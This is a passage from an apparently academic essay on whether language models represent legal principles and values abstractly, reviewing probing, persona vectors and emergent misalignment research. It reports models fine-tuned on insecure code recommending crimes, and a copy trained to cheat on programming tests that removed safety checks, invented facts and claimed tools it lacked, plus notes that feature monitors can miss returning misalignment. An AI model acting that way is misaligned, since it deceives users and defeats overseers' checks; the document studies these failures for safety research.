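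Written reasoning should fail when the model has to answer immediately. That fits the trade-secret results, where the model without extended reasoning did far worse than the others. It should also fail when choosing what to write already requires the principle. For example, a model won't mention who had the longer record unless something has made that fact relevant.

If a model assembles the principle only as it writes its reasoning, a probe at the end of the prompt would miss it, but a probe on the later text might not. Once the model has written "no one may profit from a wrong", the same words appear in its context whether the dispute concerns a market or an exam. A probe on the activations at those words would probably transfer between the two disputes, so this mechanism is a poor counterexample to the claim that competent behaviour requires an abstract representation.

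### One cause or many

The philosophers Gareth Evans and Martin Davies (not the Davies behind the CALM method) developed an account of tacit knowledge that helps to tell these mechanisms apart. It explains when someone can be said to know a theory they can't state. According to Heal's (1994) summary in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, a person tacitly knows a theory if each of its propositions corresponds to a separate element inside the person, and the causal links between these elements and the person's beliefs match the logical links in the theory. Beliefs that change together are evidence of such an element. If someone gives up one belief that depends on a proposition and loses all the others that depend on it at the same time, the beliefs probably had a common cause.

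Evans imagines a language with ten names and ten predicates, which make 100 sentences. One speaker might know the meaning of each sentence separately, while another might know the meanings of the 20 words and one rule for combining them. Both understand the same sentences, so a comprehension test can't distinguish them. But if the second speaker forgets a name, they lose all ten sentences that contain it, while the first speaker could forget any one sentence and still understand the rest.

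A third speaker might know only 20 facts, because each predicate comes with its own instructions for combining it with a name. Davies distinguishes this speaker from the second by how they revise what they know. If the way of combining words changes, the second speaker can adjust to all 100 sentences by revising one fact, while the third has to revise ten.

The same approach works for the principle that no one may profit from a wrong. Ten settings, such as markets, exams and auctions, and ten kinds of wrong, such as sabotage, bribery and forgery, give 100 types of dispute. Two models might decide all of them correctly, one with a common mechanism and one with 100 separate habits. To tell them apart, researchers could take these steps:

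1. Using only market disputes about sabotage, find activations that change the decision when patched in from the other version of the case.
2. Disable those activations while the model decides the other 99 types of dispute.
3. Disable them again while it answers control questions, such as who had the longer record or whether an unpaid fee disqualifies a trader.

The candidate mechanisms predict different results.

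| How the model decides | Disputes that change | Control questions |
|---|---|---|
| It recalls similar cases | Those that resemble the market cases | Little change |
| It has separate heuristics for each setting | Market cases | Little change |
| It has heuristics shared across settings | Most types | Those that use the same heuristics change too |
| It has one state for the principle | All types | No change |

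Analogy doesn't have a row because it could produce several of these patterns, depending on whether the model uses the same comparisons in every setting. For written reasoning, the researchers should change the text instead, for example by replacing the sentence that states the principle with one that says traders may keep whatever they gain, however they gain it. If the model was relying on that sentence, its decisions should change in exams and auctions as well as markets.

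The control questions matter because Davies's account requires a separate element for each proposition. In the chess program, removing the preference for mobile pieces might stop the queen from coming out early, so that habit has a common cause. But the change would also affect how the program used its bishops and rooks. Nothing in the program is specifically about the queen. Similarly, disabling whatever detects wrongdoing in a legal model would affect every type of dispute without showing that the model had the principle.

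Researchers could also train a model to accept an exception in market cases, for instance that a trader who confesses at once may keep the pitch. If the model then applied the exception to exams and auctions, that would suggest a mechanism common to all three. But training can create new connections, so disabling existing activations is the less ambiguous test.

Heal points out that this account places few constraints on format. Suppose someone had a spare heart inside them and could use it to predict how other people's hearts would behave. Each feature of the spare heart would affect a group of predictions, just as a proposition in a theory would. On this account, the heart would therefore count as tacit knowledge of a theory of hearts, although nothing in it resembles a sentence. A complicated set of connections in a language model could count as tacit knowledge for the same reason, even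 if a linear probe could not read it.

### When activations are a poor guide

Researchers usually choose the target of an intervention test from the strongest signals in the activations. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Representation biases* why this can mislead them. They describe a small network that learned two yes-or-no classifications, an easy one that depended linearly on the input and a hard one that was highly nonlinear. The network made no errors on new examples of either task, but the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the activations just before the output, and the hard one for only about 5%.

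Easy features produce stronger signals than hard ones partly because networks tend to learn them first. Training a network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. A network can also compute a nonlinear feature in several ways that aren't equivalent, which spreads the signal over more dimensions. Similar biases occur in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Features that are more common in the training data also produce stronger signals.

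In the Supreme Court study, the topic of a case may be an easy feature and the principle a hard one. The earlier calculation showed that with so few cases, a probe finds high-variance directions much more easily. A tenfold difference like the one in the small network could therefore determine whether the probe succeeds, even if the model computes both features perfectly.

Comparing models' activations has the same problem. A network that learned both tasks had activations much like those of a network that learned only the easy task, and quite unlike those of one that learned only the hard task. So if Qwen 2.5 32B's activations differed from those of the models that passed the probing test, we couldn't infer that it handled principles differently. Similar activations wouldn't show that two models used the same principles, either.

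Interventions help, but Lampinen and colleagues note that researchers usually use the same biased tools to choose what to intervene on. A strong intervention can also overwhelm other mechanisms that normally contribute to the answer, making one of several causes look like the only one. In the market test, researchers should therefore vary the strength of the intervention and look for a second mechanism even after the first seems to explain everything.

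Their most extreme example is homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it first. A simplified version of a real scheme shows how this is possible. To encrypt a bit $m$, which is 0 or 1, choose random whole numbers $r$ and $q$ and compute

$$c = m + 2r + kq$$

where $k$ is a secret odd number. To decrypt $c$, divide it by $k$ and check whether the remainder is odd (1) or even (0).

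Let $k$ be 101. Suppose one bit records whether a state treated two groups differently, and another whether it lacked a good justification. If both are 1, their encrypted values might be 714 and 914. Their product is 652,596, which leaves a remainder of 35 when divided by 101. The remainder is odd, so the answer is 1, meaning the treatment was unlawful. If the state had a good justification, the second value might be 509. The product is 363,426 and the remainder is 28, an even number, so the answer is 0. The multiplication combines the two considerations correctly although neither is visible in the numbers. Real schemes use enormous numbers and extra steps to stop the remainders from growing too large.

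Lampinen and colleagues conclude that a system can compute with features that are not in any straightforward format, such as a linearly decodable one. They are right that this is possible. But the encrypted system does represent both considerations, because its answers depend on them, and anyone with the key could change them and predict the result. The example therefore counts only against the view that competent behaviour requires principles to be represented in a linearly decodable form.

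The homomorphic encryption example also has little bearing on trained language models. Such encryption is too slow for many practical uses, as the researchers acknowledge, and ordinary training does not favour hiding a model's calculations from the model itself. The researchers suggest that practical constraints like these may be part of why trained networks tend to use simpler formats.

### When heuristics amount to the principle

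Those who think competent behaviour requires abstract representation have a good reply to the alternatives. If a finite set of heuristics handles every new case, it may be the principle itself, distributed across the heuristics.

The argument is roughly that heuristics that each work in only one setting will eventually fail to cover a new case, because nobody can list all the settings in which a person might profit from a wrong. A model that still answers correctly must have some heuristics that apply in settings it has never encountered. These would have to depend on features such as "committed a wrong" and "gained as a result", whatever the dispute is about, so the model must represent the principle's components abstractly. If these representations are linearly decodable, a probe can read them even when they are spread over thousands of activations.

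The same reply applies to analogy, as the algebra with the two precedents showed. A model that compares cases on the right features gives the same answers as one with a direction for the principle, but if it uses the wrong features, it fails on new kinds of dispute. Recall is more limited, because it can't provide an answer when no similar case exists.

But the reply depends on "every new case", and the language models in the legal tests were much less reliable than that. If a model gets 90% of invented disputes right, the principle might describe most of its answers without producing them. *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (1990) describes a standard view of neural networks on which this is normal. A theory of competence describes an idealised part of what the network does, but the network doesn't embody the theory, even tacitly. The paper contrasts this with a "rogue" model,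 in which one of two systems, or one aspect of a single system, does embody the theory. A language model might be like that if it gave quick answers from heuristics but applied the principle when it reasoned in writing.

The model's errors would help decide between these possibilities. If the model had the principle but sometimes misread the facts, its mistakes should cluster in long or confusing cases, whatever the setting. If it had only a bag of heuristics, it should fail consistently on short, clear cases such as the one with the stolen fruit.

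A model that handled every case might still hold the principle only in its weights. In the market example, the heuristics combine the facts using the fixed weights 1.5, 1 and 1. These are the same for every case, so no probe on activations can read them. A better set of heuristics might likewise have activations for the wrong, the gain and the causal link between them, with the principle only in the weights that combine them. Evans's second speaker is similar, since the rule for combining words is a way of processing them rather than another word.

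A linear probe could still succeed on such a model by combining the ingredients itself. Its success would show that the ingredients were available in an abstract form, but not that the model had combined them at the layer the probe read. To find the principle, researchers would have to change the weights that combine the ingredients and see whether decisions about markets, exams and elections all changed together.

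## Is the answer the same for a model's own values?

The legal tests require a model to apply a principle, but a value has to affect what a model does when nobody mentions that value. For example, a model asked whether a lender may hide a fee can recall the law on disclosure. But if someone asks it to write an advertisement for the loan, its honesty shows only in whether and how it discloses the fee.

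This difference affects what a probe can find. Whether equal protection applies varies from case to case, so a model that applies it correctly needs an internal state that varies too. But a model's honesty could be the same in every conversation. Suppose one activation makes a model's answers more honest and equals 3 on every prompt. A linear probe trained on the model's activations across prompts can't find it, because a constant can't predict anything that varies. Researchers who look for traits therefore have to create the variation, either by instructing a model to behave in opposite ways or by comparing it with a retrained copy.

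### Persona vectors

Chen, Arditi and colleagues at Anthropic took the first approach in 2025. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or hallucination (making up facts). Researchers instruct the model to show the trait in one set of responses, $D^+$, and not to show it in another, $D^-$. They then subtract the average activations:

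$$v = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h(x) - \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h(x)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the average activation at one layer over the tokens of response $x$. Adding a multiple of $v$ while the model writes should strengthen the trait, and subtracting it should weaken it.

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tried this with sycophancy and hallucination on instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Qwen 2.5. Subtracting the vector brought the trait below 6% and left coherence above 89%, except for hallucination in Llama, where coherence fell to 40%.

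They also tested preventative steering, which adds the vector during fine-tuning on examples of the unwanted trait and removes it afterwards. Adding the vector reduces the training pressure to build the trait into the weights. This was less effective. Without steering, the fine-tuned models showed the trait 89 to 100% of the time. At the highest steering strength, sycophancy fell to between 28 and 76%, depending on the model, and hallucination to between 70 and 95%.

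The hallucination vector affected safety more than it affected hallucination. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the success rate of harmful requests from one safety benchmark fell from 72% to 4%, while hallucination fell only to 77%. Fine-tuning on made-up answers had apparently weakened the model's refusals, and the vector may have mostly prevented this. The sycophancy vector had small effects on safety that differed between benchmarks. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small effects could be noise, but the fall from 72% to 4% is unlikely to be.

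A vector's name can therefore be misleading. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes five vectors for different traits, all of which mainly made the model act more on its own and ask the user less often. The vector for persistence changed autonomy by 1.29 standard deviations but persistence by only 0.52.

The effects also depend on the setting. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested 36 vectors and found that they had much less effect on summaries and emails than on responses to the kind of prompts used to extract them. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), steering a model's personality had no observable effect when the prompt described a character for it to play. A value that a prompt could override in this way would be a weak safeguard.

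### Traits that a model already has

Most work on persona vectors studies faults, but the necessity claim is about competence, so good conduct is the closest parallel. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) extracted vectors for 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Nine of these traits, including being ethical and collaborative, concerned how a model carries out tasks. Both models already showed all nine strongly, and adding the vectors raised the scores by an average of only 3.8 points out of 100 in Qwen3-8B and 2.4 in gpt-oss-20b. For general traits such as sarcasm, the average increases were 21.4 and 11.3 points.

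A score of 95 can't rise by more than 5 points, however important the direction is, so a small gain doesn't show whether good conduct depends on a direction in the way that sarcasm does. *PERSONA* (2026) reports the same ceiling for traits such as being dependable. The informative test would be to subtract the vector for "ethical" and see whether the model behaves worse, but Zeng and colleagues steered only in the positive direction.

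Their attempt to find a vector for "evil" in gpt-oss-20b shows how extraction can fail for reasons unrelated to the model's representations. The model refused to write the evil responses, so the standard method had no activations to average. But a vector extracted from a fine-tuned copy worked on the original model. Someone using only the standard method might have concluded that the model had no direction for evil.

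### Emergent misalignment

The other way to create variation is to retrain the model. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on about 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The models then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. This is called emergent misalignment: narrow harmful training changes a model's behaviour broadly. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of sampled answers were misaligned on eight selected questions, and 6% on a wider set of 48.

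When the training prompts presented identical code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared. The models therefore seem to have learned something about the kind of character who would write such code, as well as the code itself.

Turner and colleagues reproduced the effect in much smaller models. One with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and remained 99% coherent, according to the summary by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Soligo and colleagues then took a similar model and subtracted its average activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned ones. Adding the resulting direction to an aligned model made it misaligned. Removing it from several models that had become misaligned through different training made them more aligned, so the direction was not specific to one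 kind of bad advice.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to look for the cause in GPT-4o. They compared the features before and after training on incorrect advice, took 1,000 that had become more active, and steered the model with each. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, is active in ordinary text mostly on speech by morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it from misaligned versions made them behave better. They limited the steering strength so that at most 10% of answers became incoherent.

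The feature also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones, which is less surprising given that the researchers had chosen features that became more active in misaligned models. The steering results are better evidence, though they also show that misalignment isn't a single trait. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm feature did increase factual errors.

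### Blocking the direction during training

If training creates broad misalignment by strengthening an existing direction, blocking that direction during training should prevent it. Nadaf tested this on Qwen 2.5 14B. To find the direction, Nadaf gave the model the same response twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. Any difference in the activations over the response therefore had to come from the description.

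Nadaf did this for four unrelated kinds of topic, including code and sport, and got a four-dimensional subspace for each. On a scale from 0 to 1, the subspaces overlapped by 0.513 on average, compared with about 0.0008 (4/5,120) for random ones. The subspaces were therefore largely the same across topics.

Removing this subspace throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size left them at 27.5%. When Nadaf added the subspace to the model without fine-tuning, misaligned answers rose as the strength increased, reaching 45.4%. A random vector of the same size had no such effect. These results are much stronger evidence that a direction affects behaviour than the steering experiment on Supreme Court cases provided.

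However, blocking the subspace also prevented the model from learning the narrow task. Its score for giving the bad advice in its training data fell from 0.902 to 0. The subspace may therefore carry the ability to play a bad character at all, rather than whatever makes bad conduct spread. In this model, the subspace was needed for the misalignment to develop, but removing it after the model had become misaligned eliminated only 36% of the misalignment.

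Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, used a gentler method on Llama 3.1 8B. They identified 20 sparse-autoencoder features that could both cause and reverse misalignment, then added a penalty to the training objective:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_k \max\left(0,\; z_k - z_k^{\text{original}}\right)^2$$

Here $z_k$ is the activity of feature $k$ in the model during training, and $z_k^{\text{original}}$ is its activity in a frozen copy of the original model. The penalty is zero unless training strengthens the feature. For features that weaken as a model becomes misaligned, the sign is reversed. Across six kinds of bad advice, the penalty reduced misalignment by 93% on average. Incoherent answers increased by only 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the narrow task fell by about 4%.

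But the misalignment came back when training continued for longer. Ustaomeroglu and Qu traced it to other features at or before the layer they had blocked. They searched the same layer again and found a second set of features that could also steer the model, and blocking both sets kept misalignment lower.

This is some of the best evidence against the idea that a broad trait requires one particular direction, because training produced similar behaviour through a different set of features. But the researchers found those features in the same way as the first set, so the result isn't evidence that the behaviour can occur without any readable direction.

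### Probes for moral principles

Recklessness and sycophancy are broad traits. A moral principle such as fairness is more like equal protection, because it applies only in some situations. The evidence that models represent such principles abstractly is much weaker than the evidence for broad traits.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, fitted probes for six concerns that some moral psychologists treat as basic: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. Each probe had to distinguish sentences involving its concern from neutral sentences of similar length, structure and topic. In OLMo-2 1B, a small base model, every probe reached 100% accuracy at its best layer. But each test set had at most 16 sentences, and a perfect score on 16 is compatible with a true accuracy of 79%.

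The six directions had an average cosine of 0.26, an angle of about 75 degrees, compared with 0.013 for six concepts unrelated to morality. This overlap may come from a modest component common to all moral content, but it could also arise because moral sentences tend to be more emotional, as Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges. Either way, a base model has not been trained to behave well, so detecting moral content is not enough for good conduct.

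Components that process moral content may not be specific to morality either. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) examined 14 models and found attention heads that contribute to a model's preference for positive words when describing the better of two versions of a sentence. With one kind of prompt, these heads carried 5.0 times as much of the effect as ten random heads on moral pairs, but also 4.8 times as much on normative pairs and 4.0 times as much on descriptive ones. The heads seem to help the model judge whether almost anything is good or bad.

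*Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) tested transfer to new wording, which matters most for version (c) of the necessity claim. Each scenario came with two questions, one about whether the action was acceptable given a social rule and one about its effects on the people involved. In Qwen 2.5 7B, a linear probe distinguished the two kinds of question perfectly on held-out scenarios.

Shi then wrote 32 new items whose phrasing didn't appear in the training data:

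| Method | Held-out scenarios | New phrasings |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on activations | 100% | 59.4% |
| Classifier using single words | 100% | 50.0% |
| Classifier using word pairs | 100% | 43.8% |
| List of keywords chosen by hand | 87.9% | 75.0% |

The probe got 19 of the 32 right, and someone guessing would do at least that well about one time in five. Shi argues that beating the word classifiers shows the probe detected more than the templates' vocabulary. With so few items, the difference is too small to establish that, and the keyword list did better than the probe.

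The same problem appeared when Shi left out one source of scenarios at a time. The probe was at least 90% accurate on three sources but only 51.7% accurate on the fourth, where both kinds of question began with almost the same words.

Steering along the probe's direction nevertheless changed the model's judgments about twice as much as steering along either of two random directions. A direction can therefore affect answers even if there is little evidence that it represents anything beyond wording. Even a perfect probe here would have shown only that the model distinguishes two ways of asking a question, which, as Shi notes, is different from having a moral theory.

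### What a well-behaved model needs

The experiments on emergent misalignment, unlike the legal experiments, support the claim that models represent at least some broad traits in a way that both transfers, as version (c) requires, and influences behaviour, as version (d) requires. In several model families, a direction or small subspace affects behaviour across unrelated topics, and the best of these experiments include random controls.

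The experiments don't show that every well-behaved model needs such a direction. They mostly show how models come to behave badly, and that blocking the relevant directions made them behave better. None of them found that removing a direction for honesty from an honest model made it start lying. Even that result would concern only one model, and another honest model might rely on many narrow habits, such as disclosing fees in advertisements and admitting errors in code, with no common state behind them.

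A model without a readable direction will not necessarily misbehave, either. The model that Nadaf trained without the reckless subspace gave no misaligned answers. Its good conduct may have depended on other directions, which nobody had removed. In that case, a missing direction is a warning only if researchers know that the model has no other basis for behaving well.

A shared direction is nonetheless more plausible for a value than for a legal principle. A constant push in one direction can make a model more cautious on every topic, even if the model doesn't compute how caution applies to each one. Equal protection can't work like this, because a constant push towards it would produce the wrong answer in many cases. Evidence that broad traits have shared directions is therefore only weak evidence that legal principles do.

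### A prediction about unfamiliar cases

The Supreme Court study suggests that probing could reveal problems that behavioural tests miss. Some steered models wrote opinions much like ordinary ones, but the models behaved unpredictably elsewhere. Similarly, a model might look principled on test cases but not be so on others, and its activations might reveal this. The idea is reasonable, but the study didn't test it. The author already knew which opinions came from steered models, and reports no case in which a probe predicted a failure.

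If the idea is right, then among models with equal scores on familiar cases, those with weaker representations of a principle or value should fail more often on unfamiliar ones. Comparing a dozen models on invented election disputes, as proposed earlier, would test this for a legal principle, and the same design would work for a value. But a dozen models may be too few. Researchers would need about 30 independent models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of −0.5 between how well a probe transfers and how often the model fails, with scores on familiar cases held fixed. With a dozen models, the correlation would have to be about −0.75 or stronger to give them the same chance.

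Nobody appears to have published this test for legal principles or for values. Zeng and Wang found that more regular geometry went with better generalisation in their game, but they compared sessions pooled across models, not models with equal scores.

The closest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues. When 5% of the training data was insecure code or bad health advice, the toxic persona feature was more active, but the model's misalignment score was still zero. The score rose above zero only when the share of bad data reached about 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was therefore an early sign that training on a larger share of bad data would cause misalignment, but it did not show that the model trained on 5% bad data would misbehave on unfamiliar prompts.

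Another of their experiments comes closer to testing the prediction. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4o on solutions that cheated on programming tests and another on solutions that didn't. Both scored zero on the main misalignment test, but the toxic persona feature was more active in the copy that had learned to cheat. On further tests, this copy more often removed safety checks, made up facts when asked impossible questions and claimed to have used tools it didn't have. This fits the prediction, but it is only one comparison, and anyone who had seen the training data could have guessed which copy would do worse. The prediction is also about whether a good feature is weak, and the experiment measured a harmful one. Finally, adding the toxic persona feature didn't increase false claims about tools, so it probably didn't cause all three failures.

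Probes are also likely to miss some failures. In the BLOCK-EM experiments, misalignment returned while the penalty was still suppressing the original 20 features, so a monitor that watched only those features would probably have missed it. Commercial models are even harder to check because outside auditors don't have access to their activations. The Supreme Court author hopes that open models could help to predict what closed ones represent. But *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026), which had access to both models' activations, found that probes for ethical reasoning did 32.5 to 47.6% worse on another model than probes fitted to that model.

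Testing the prediction on small open models would take fairly little compute. Researchers could fine-tune many copies of one model on different mixtures of good and bad advice, and keep those that make no errors on a standard set of questions. They should record how well an honesty probe transfers in each copy before giving the copies tasks that never mention honesty, such as the loan advertisement. They should also control for how similar each task is to the training data, since *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) proposes that bad conduct spreads most to prompts whose activations overlap with those of the training prompts. If that overlap predicted the failures and the honesty probe did not improve the prediction, the probe would not be detecting the weakness that the Supreme Court author had in mind.
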